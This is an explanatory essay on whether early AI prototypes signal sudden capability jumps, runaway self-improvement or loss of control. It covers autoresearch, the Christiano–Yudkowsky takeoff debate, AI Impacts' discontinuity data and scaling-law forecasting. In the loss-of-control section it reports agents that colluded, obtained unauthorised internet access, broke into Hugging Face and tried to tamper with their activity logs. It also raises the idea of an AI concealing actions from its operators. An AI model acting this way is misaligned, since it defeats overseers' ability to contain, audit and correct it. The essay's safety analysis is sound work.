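# Whether Early AI Systems Signal Sudden Jumps in Capability or Runaway Risk

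## Early systems, sudden jumps, runaway growth and loss of control

An early prototype is a small, weak or first version of an AI system that shows a capability in limited form. It might improve a piece of its own code, copy itself to another computer, or solve a handful of problems of a kind that no machine had solved before. Forecasters and AI safety researchers study such systems for early signs of a sudden jump in what AI can do, growth that feeds on itself, or a loss of human control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades people could debate this only in the abstract, but prototypes now exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems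 now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

One early system, which Andrej Karpathy called autoresearch, appeared in March 2026. Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, left the AI program running for two days with instructions to improve the training of a small language model. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the program ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied the same changes to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

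A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the model on examples, measuring the error, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Compute means the amount of calculation this takes, or the chips that do it. Scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and compute used to train it. An agent is a model that can use tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs.

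Autoresearch runs as a loop, according to VentureBeat. The agent receives a training script and a fixed compute budget, typically five minutes on one chip. It reads the code, makes a change (such as a different learning rate or a deeper network) and runs the training. Then it checks the model's error on text held back from training. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

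Kahn reports that some people saw this as close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then contributes more. Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of automatic tuning methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent was a language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. He also predicted that every leading laboratory would do the same at larger scale, and called the remaining work "just engineering".

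Nobody in this exchange disputed the 700 experiments or the 11%. The same kind of split appeared at a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes some observers who see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in AI-assisted research, and others who see something as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

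### Four separate claims

People who treat a prototype as the start of an intelligence explosion often make several claims at once. They may mean that AI will improve fast, that its abilities will suddenly depart from their past trend, that improvements will lead to further improvements, or that people will lose control of the result. Good's story combines all four. But each claim can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one may have almost no bearing on another.

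Progress can be fast and still follow a smooth curve that forecasters can extend. Chan and colleagues note that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Doubling every three months amounts to sixteenfold growth in a year, yet they describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady".

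A sudden jump, which researchers call a discontinuity, is progress far above what the past trend predicted. Researchers measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose explosive power far exceeded anything chemical explosives had achieved. Any further gain still had to come from human physicists and engineers, because a bomb cannot do research. An AI system could likewise leap ahead on some task because of a new training method and then improve no faster than its predecessors had.

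Growth can also feed on itself without running away. Chan and colleagues cite a feedback loop that existed long before the present debate, in which better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. CeSIA lists computer processing power among the technologies whose progress has been fairly continuous. Whether a loop runs away depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. If an AI system makes its successor 10% better, the successor manages a further 5%, and each later gain is half the one before, the series levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though improvement is recursive at every step. Runaway growth requires each gain to cause a larger further gain without added outside inputs, a condition that economists can state exactly.

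The usual term, "recursive self-improvement", obscures this difference. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it to explosions, but also to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out and cases where humans still do almost all the work. A claim of recursive self-improvement can therefore be true and still be very little help in predicting what follows. In July 2026 the company Weco announced "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement" after its agent had spent eight unattended days rebuilding the software around its own research work (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't establish whether another eight days would yield more or less improvement than the first eight.

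Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer stop, correct or contain an AI system. It can happen slowly and without any growth in the system's capability. Even an unintelligent computer worm can spread beyond its author's control. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Chan and colleagues summarise, is a larger example, though not yet loss of control in the full sense. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. No intelligence explosion preceded this. Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how agents can get past containment, but their main concern is more capable systems that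 might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure.

A company could also speed up its research a good deal with AI and keep people in charge of it. Ball, who works at OpenAI, points out in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice in the field. He regards a narrower practice as plainly dangerous, namely letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but also notes that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

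Although these claims are separate, believing one can be a reason to believe another. Toner and colleagues describe two ways automated research can weaken control: people review less of the work as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves them less time to notice a problem and intervene. So someone who comes to believe in runaway growth has reason to worry more about control. Loss of control is much weaker evidence of runaway growth, because agents that break out of a badly secured test may not have become any better at AI research.

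Measured against this list, autoresearch is modest. An 11% gain on a small model does not establish a fast trend, let alone a break in one. The agent also did not improve its own ability to do research. Kahn explains that it was adjusting the training code of a different and much less sophisticated model, although VentureBeat describes it as reading "its own source code". The agent's task was also tightly bounded. According to an analyst cited by Kahn, it had one file it could modify, one metric to optimise, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The case that autoresearch is an early sign of something larger rests on Karpathy's forecast that laboratories will scale the method up.

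### Speed and continuity of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to far beyond human ability. The word "slow" has long confused arguments about it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling the world economy in four years would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. By "slow", Christiano meant that a period of very rapid growth would come before a period of even faster growth.

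In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon complains that people take "slow" to mean extra years, and would rather they called takeoffs "smooth" or "sharp". He weakly suspects that a smooth takeoff would arrive sooner, because AI contributes to AI research throughout, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

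CeSIA treats the speed and continuity of a takeoff as independent, so any combination is possible. Capabilities might grow over years along a predictable curve, as they did between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. They might instead double every month, then every week, then every day, and still follow a predictable pattern. Sudden breakthroughs might interrupt either course, so even a takeoff lasting many years could contain several surprises.

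The speed of AI progress determines how long people have to respond once they have understood a warning, while its continuity determines whether prototypes provide a usable warning at all. If abilities grow smoothly, safety measures that work on today's systems have a fair chance of working on somewhat stronger ones, and researchers can estimate when they will need better measures. If abilities jump, researchers may learn little about a strong system even by studying a weak one carefully.

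Whether progress looks gradual or sudden also depends on what researchers measure. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Toner and colleagues value benchmarks because other people can reproduce the results, and because models usually have an ability before companies put it to use, so rising scores can give early notice. But they object that benchmarks do not reflect real working conditions. Benchmarks under-represent what they call "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, or no clear test of success. A model can therefore score well on clearly defined problems and still perform poorly on the rest of a researcher's job.

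### How a prototype counts as evidence

A forecaster who wants to learn from a prototype needs a starting probability, or prior. This can come from the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. CeSIA notes that technological discontinuities have historically been rare, and that some researchers see this as evidence for a continuous takeoff. For runaway growth in AI, good comparisons are scarce, so the prior involves a lot of judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 10%.

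Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how new evidence should change a probability, requires two more numbers: how likely the observation is if runaway growth is coming, and how likely it is if runaway growth is not coming. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest with odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the probability of runaway growth starts at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A demonstration that would be 90% likely if runaway growth were coming and 60% likely if it were not has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so seeing it raises the odds to 1.5 to 9 and the probability to about 14%. An observation that would be 50% likely if runaway growth were coming and 5% likely if it were not has a ratio of 10, so seeing it instead raises the odds to 10 to 9 and the probability to about 53%.

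| Observation | Likely if runaway growth is coming | Likely if it is not | Probability if it appears | Probability if it fails to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common demonstration | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Rare sign | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |

The last column is easy to overlook. If nearly everyone expects a demonstration to succeed, its failure would be more informative than its success.

Autoresearch belongs near the top row, if not above it. Even if AI progress were going to stall in a few years, researchers would still automate the tuning of small models, because each trial takes little compute, the score is unambiguous, and AutoML had already done a version of the job. The demonstration may be impressive, but it is therefore weak evidence of runaway growth. Six independent observations with a ratio of 1.5 would together outweigh a single observation with a ratio of 10, but repeated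 demonstrations of the same technique are not independent, so they add less evidence. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on company data and got a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. Once Karpathy's loop had worked, that result was likely whether or not AI progress was going to stall.

Toner and colleagues found the same difficulty among the experts at their workshop. They describe an "explosion" model and a "fizzle" model of automated research. AI takes over a growing share of the work in both, so a rising share does little to show which model is right. The models differ over whether the extra research output is enough to drive further compounding gains or capabilities plateau. Participants could also explain away findings that didn't fit their views. When AI systems had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, one person saw a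 bottleneck, while another could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once someone fixed them. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to settle the disagreement in advance.

A dispute in November 2026 was about this kind of weighing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had studied research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ball quotes its finding that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Many forecasters then shortened their timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the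 direction of the change but not with its timing: "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" The complaint has a basis in arithmetic. If a forecaster was already 95% sure of seeing such a finding, seeing it can raise a 10% probability to at most about 10.5%.

Ball reports that other critics attacked the likelihood ratio itself. Some pointed to the missing data, and some observed that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. More compute would speed up progress whether or not AI had begun to accelerate its own development, so a doubled rate of progress is much less surprising without runaway growth than it first appears. It would be more revealing if progress kept accelerating while compute and staff stayed flat. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the historical record, which is that software improved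 while compute grew rapidly, so estimates of the gains from better software may include gains that the extra compute made possible.

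## How often technologies jump, and whether AI should be expected to

One way to set a prior for a sudden jump in AI is to count how often other technologies have jumped. The most direct attempt is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop.

The researchers began with inventions that looked abrupt, such as the cotton gin. For each one, they picked a metric the invention might have affected, gathered historical figures, and judged how fast the metric had been rising before. They then compared each new figure with the level expected at the earlier rate, and expressed the difference as years of progress at that rate. In their example, a metric has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100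 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technologies improve by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount. The conversion then runs through doublings:

years early = doubling time × number of doublings above the predicted level

Suppose a metric doubles every 5 years, and a new machine reaches eight times the level predicted for that date. Eight is three doublings (2 × 2 × 2), so the machine is 3 × 5 = 15 years ahead of the trend.

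AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large". It calls a jump "robust" if its researchers judge that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new figure fell well outside any plausible continuation.

Jumps are measured in years of progress at the old rate, so a technology that is already improving quickly will hardly ever show a large one. If a metric doubles every three months, as the length of task that AI can complete has recently done, an eightfold leap equals only nine months of progress. A ten-year jump would take 40 doublings, or roughly a trillionfold improvement. The apparent smoothness of the AI cases in the collection is therefore not very reassuring. Chess programs' ratings had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies only one jump in them,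 in 2007, equivalent to a little over five years of progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current era of neural networks, did not produce a ten-year jump either, though there were only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

### What the count found

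AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them larger than a century. Most of these came from trends so irregular that a departure from them has little significance. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

One of the ten is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. AI Impacts explains that ships had held the speed record for the crossing until then, and that passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had been improving more quickly since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles, so their progress did not affect the record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, they went about four times as fast as the best liner. That was a jump of 351 years in the speed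 of carrying a military payload across the ocean. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

The intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, and AI Impacts thinks an observer could have forecast it. A missile has to reach a certain speed to get to another continent, and rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. Earlier short-range rockets could not cross an ocean, but anyone who tracked their speed had usable warning of the jump.

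The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The size of British warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola than an exponential, steepening towards infinity at a definite date in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that hyperbola, but about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. It apparently never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

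Nuclear weapons are the case that people most often compare with AI. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Explosives had been doubling in power about every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings. Based on these endpoints alone, the jump was equal to about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years. If we assume instead that explosives had been improving by a steady amount each year, the same endpoints give about three million years.

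The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of curve, as these figures from AI Impacts show:

| Event | Jump on one measure | Result on another |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight | No clear progress in explosive power per unit of cost |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,085 years in the speed of a short message | Slower than a ship for messages over about 1,400 words |
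| Eiffel Tower | About 10,000 years in the tallest structure ever built | 54 years in the tallest structure standing at the time |
| *Great Eastern* | About 400 years against exponential growth | 11 or 13 years against hyperbolic growth |

AI Impacts looked for abrupt cases when building the collection, so it offers its frequencies as only a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It also describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable and expects many minor errors to remain.

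Even if the figures are right, the base rate depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which suggests a 2% chance over twenty years. But 1.4% of all new data points were large, robust jumps, so a metric with twenty new data points over the same period would have about a 25% chance of at least one. These estimates differ because several trends include centuries in which almost nothing happened. AI developers publish new results constantly, so counting by years may give too low a rate for AI, while counting by results includes every minor record as another chance for a large jump. This record supports little more than a prior somewhere between 2% and 25%, and the selection of abrupt cases is a reason to prefer the lower part of that range.

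AI Impacts found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discoveries of the late 1980s, for example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, which would matter a great deal if it held for AI. AI Impacts warns that this observation was quick and needs checking, and the *Great Eastern* is a clear exception.

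### Reasons to expect AI to differ

A low base rate of jumps would matter less if AI differed from other technologies in some relevant way. AI Impacts collected the arguments that AI is different when it had verified only about five past jumps. None of the arguments convinced it to depart from what it then called an extremely low base rate. It later found that jumps were more common than it had thought, and it treats the question about AI as open.

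The most persistent argument for expecting a jump in AI comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans have science and industry. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate between Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase made much difference to the world. Most increases in the size of AI models might likewise bring modest gains, while one transforms the world.

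Christiano answers that natural selection favored chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for skill with technology, so a small change that would have greatly improved that skill could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and would use such a change as soon as they could. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, in which case individual brains improved less abruptly than human achievements suggest.

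Yudkowsky thinks the example is still relevant despite this. He argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small genetic change was able to extend an animal's abilities to an enormous range of new problems, so such changes exist and AI researchers might find one. That seems right, but it shows only that such a jump is possible. A forecaster cannot infer from one case how often such changes occur, or whether developers would come upon one suddenly or approach it through a series of weaker systems.

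Christiano's answer also has a limit, because it could be correct about commercial value and still allow sudden changes in abilities that matter mainly for safety. It relies on developers trying to improve usefulness, and he accepts that features nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly. Developers have a strong reason to improve an AI's ability to write code, but no customer is paying for an ability to evade the AI's operators.

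Another argument for a jump is that researchers are missing one key insight. Intelligence might rest on something simple, which would explain why evolution found it relatively quickly, and whoever discovers it would make a huge advance in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. Before accepting the argument, it would want evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Christiano likewise thinks that past progress in AI has depended relatively little on single insights. New techniques can transform an individual project, but he expects them to make less difference at the frontier, where teams have already found the easy improvements.

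The remaining argument is that a technology can improve steadily and still jump in usefulness when it crosses a threshold, as a boat does when it can first reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would leap, but the gun would be so much more expensive that buyers would see no great jump in value for money. AI Impacts says it does not know how well supported this theory is, but its own data support it slightly. Jumps of ten years or more appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and in two of the six that measured something closer to the product's purpose.

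Thresholds do cause jumps in things people care about, as the Atlantic flight shows. In the AI version of this argument, the threshold is human ability, and everyone switches to a machine once it is slightly better than people. But people differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. Unless the range of human ability turns out to be very narrow, AI would pass through many small thresholds instead of one large one.

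### Christiano and Yudkowsky on first versions

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. He reasoned that if one company could raise enough money to build an AI capable of taking over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, built an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits in the meantime.

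His test for whether those earlier effects occurred is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects it to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Growth of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% in successive years would pass the test, since output more than doubles over the four years before the last one. Growth that went from 3% to 30% to 300% would fail. A takeoff can therefore pass the test in about five years, whereas AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved the word "slow" for one lasting decades or centuries.

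Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless researchers first learn to control it, went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that a weaker version of advanced AI will come first, but disagree about how much earlier it will come and how much it will do. Yudkowsky argues that the effect of a first version depends on the technology. He notes that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their 1903 aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and that nobody dropped a nuclear bomb a tenth as powerful a year before Hiroshima.

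His main example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled in a squash court at the University of Chicago. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to some number *k* of neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, a single starting neutron eventually produces a limited total:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.999 the total is 1,000 and the reaction dies away, but at *k* = 1.001 it keeps growing until something stops it. The two reactors would be almost identical. Yudkowsky says that an hour before the Chicago reactor sustained its reaction, it could almost do so. He thinks AI that improves itself will behave the same way, with perhaps a month, or even an hour, between a system that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is great at it.

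The mathematics supports him on the main point, since a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in results. But the total is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at *k* = 0.99 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999, so anyone counting neutrons would see the number climb steeply before the threshold, even while there was almost no useful power. Whether that is enough warning depends on how quickly *k* is rising. Neither man could measure the equivalent quantity for AI in 2021, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the overall rate of AI progress at all.

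Christiano's best reply is that if some future AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off first. This is persuasive as long as the earlier system exists, works at all, and has an operator willing to run it. Yudkowsky disputes each condition. He argues that a system below the threshold might achieve nothing, however long it ran. Regulators might keep a valuable product off the market, so that its effects never appear in economic statistics. And an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions from its operators might wait until it could hide them all.

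Yudkowsky doubts that investors reliably put large sums into the right technology before a breakthrough. Inventors built the Wright Flyer and the first atomic reactor on the fringes of much larger fields. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, came from what he describes as a team of about 15 people, at a time when companies were spending billions on other software. Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the records, and he estimates that the jump equaled a few years of progress. He expects such jumps to disappear from AI as spending rises.

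The money has to be going into the particular approach that works, so total spending does not settle this. Christiano's condition seems to hold well enough for a prototype like autoresearch, because any leading laboratory can try the method. The history of slightly worse systems would be much less useful if one group had built a self-improving system on an idea that nobody else was pursuing.

AI Impacts' figures for nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky on explosive power, which jumped enormously. They are more favourable to Christiano on cost per unit of explosive power, which showed no clear jump, although the evidence on cost is weak. But a weapon's effect on a war depends on more than that cost. Similarly, an AI that was poor value for money could still be the first one able to do something irreversible.

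Christiano's predictions were more definite than Yudkowsky's, which is a point in his favour. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, would quickly reach some revenue below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. Neither outcome would be strong evidence for his view, because it allows for both. The two did later agree on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

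The essay on Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky reports that even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He also told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

### AI revenue as evidence

In 2023 Christiano argued that evidence on the question had begun to appear. He expected general AI systems to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the opposing view, explosive growth could begin when they were earning far less, which he took to mean anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a range of six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue in 2023 would be around $1 billion, two factors of ten above the bottom of that range.

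A believer in fast takeoff who had spread the probability evenly over those six factors of ten would have expected a one-in-three chance of takeoff by then. Under the gradual view, the lack of a takeoff by then was nearly certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5, in favour of gradual takeoff. If there were still no takeoff at $100 billion a year, four of the six factors of ten would have passed and the ratio would be 3. A forecaster who started at even odds would then put gradual takeoff at 75%.

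These numbers depend heavily on where the range begins. One critic pointed out that the translation industry alone was supposedly worth about $60 billion a year, and that AI had obviously been able to take part of it for decades. If everyone already expected AI to earn at least $1 billion a year before any takeoff, the range should start there, and revenue of $1 billion is no evidence. Reaching $100 billion would then give a ratio of 2 instead of 3.

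The same critic also objected that Christiano had attributed to the fast view a prediction it never made. Someone can believe that today's language models are a different kind of thing from the AI that will eventually take off, without having an opinion about how much money language models will earn. Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed has to address their economic impact, because if language models transform the economy before the other kind of AI arrives, then takeoff was gradual, whatever happens afterwards. He is right, but this means that the decisive evidence would be revenue of trillions of dollars a year. Revenue in the billions is mostly evidence against the idea that a handful of people in a basement will build world-changing AI before anyone else has made money from AI.

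About eight years after *Takeoff Speeds*, another critic made a simpler objection: world output had not doubled in four years or in eight, and AI had no discernible effect on it, so takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun and could hardly have proved gradual. The critic added that if extremely powerful AI arrived within a few years, there would be no time for a four-year doubling to come first. Christiano had acknowledged something close to this in 2023, saying that the most realistic case for fast takeoff was that powerful AI might come too soon for weaker systems to have had much economic impact. Fast-growing revenue can therefore support either side, because it suggests that weaker systems are having an effect but may also be a sign that stronger ones are close.

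### Christiano's statement of September 2026

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and published a statement warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these numbers were a rough expression of his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

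His reasoning starts with AI taking over AI research entirely, which he thought could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. These AI systems would then make improvements that produced more and better AI researchers. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought it suggested that this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of compute. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. That would be close to twenty times the recent pace. He also took recent incidents as evidence that AI agents can come to undermine human control because developers train them to get as much reward as they can.

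Christiano concedes a good deal about speed and timing. If AI automated its own research within a few years and became superintelligent about six months later, that would probably fail his 2018 test, because world output would have had little chance to double over four years first. He also concedes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

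He does not say that this sequence is the most likely one, and his figures imply an 85% chance of getting through three years without such a catastrophe. He also does not accept Yudkowsky's account of first versions. In 2021 he described AI making research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months and once more three months later, and he considered that continuous progress. In the path he describes in 2026, AI systems still take part in research before they take it over, so weaker versions still come before the dangerous ones, though perhaps by only a few months rather than the years he expected in 2018.

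## Predicting a large model's abilities from small ones

Christiano expects weaker versions of a dangerous AI to come first, but they are useful as a warning only if people can predict from them what a stronger version will do. AI developers need to make the same kind of prediction when they plan a large model, because they cannot afford to find out by training it several times. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that training one model with a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) costs as much as training 65,536 models with four million. Developers therefore train many small models, look for a pattern in the results, and extend it to the size they want.

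### From compute to loss to task score

They usually begin with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. At 90% it is 0.11. The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as models grow, and according to Lourie and colleagues the most widely used description of the fall is this formula:

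L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Forecasters estimate the other five numbers by fitting the curve to results from small models. *E* is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

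Training compute, *C*, is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. With the best possible split, both shrinking terms fall at the same rate, and the formula reduces to a power law:

L − E is proportional to 1 / Cᵏ, where k = ab / (a + b)

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3. Then *k* is 0.15, and a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above *E*. If *E* is 1.7 and a small model has a loss of 2.7, a model with 100 times the compute should reach 2.2, and one with 10,000 times should reach 1.95.

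Forecasters cannot tell from a loss of 1.95 whether a model can write a working program. So they also plot each small model's score on a task against its loss and fit a second curve to those points. They use the first curve to predict the large model's loss from its planned size and data, and the second to estimate its score from that loss.

Tests on small models can give good predictions of a large model's scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would score on 30 benchmarks. It predicted the loss on each task and converted that into a score. The predictions were about 2–3% off on four of the benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

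### Errors in the extrapolation

The loss curve is the most reliable part of the method, but the whole field has drawn a wrong conclusion from it at least once. According to Lourie and colleagues, an influential 2020 study recommended increasing parameters much faster than data, and the early large language models got too little training as a result. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

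Lourie and colleagues think the main problem is poor tuning. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations a law appeared, but it was imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A weak result from a small model may therefore reflect its settings more than its size. Because this error is greatest for the smallest models, it also changes the slope of the curve.

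Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to several independent samples of training runs. The curves agreed closely near the tested sizes but spread apart at larger sizes, because the estimates of *E* varied widely. Most of a small model's loss lies above *E*, so its results contain little information about the value of *E*, which makes up most of the loss at very large scale.

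Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. When each version had its own estimate of *E*, the law predicted that the one that did worse in the tests would overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested, but when the two shared one estimate, it predicted that the worse one would never catch up. The same training runs can thus support opposite forecasts depending on how *E* is estimated, and Lourie and colleagues advise trusting the law mainly near the data.

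The link between loss and task score is weaker still. Earlier work found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Another finding is that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only if they have the same training data. Someone comparing two designs can keep the data fixed, but someone forecasting a company's next product usually can't, because the company may change the data. If it does, neither the old loss curve nor the old scores are a safe guide.

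Benchmarks add errors of their own. Heineman and colleagues found that the score of a single model with a billion parameters moved over a range of 1.7 percentage points on a set of science questions during the last part of its training, for no reason except random variation from one saved copy to the next. They define two quantities to compare benchmarks:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models with similar compute

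noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last saved copies of one model

If a group of models scores between 40% and 50% and averages 45%, the signal is 0.22. If one model's late scores average 45% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the noise is 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11.

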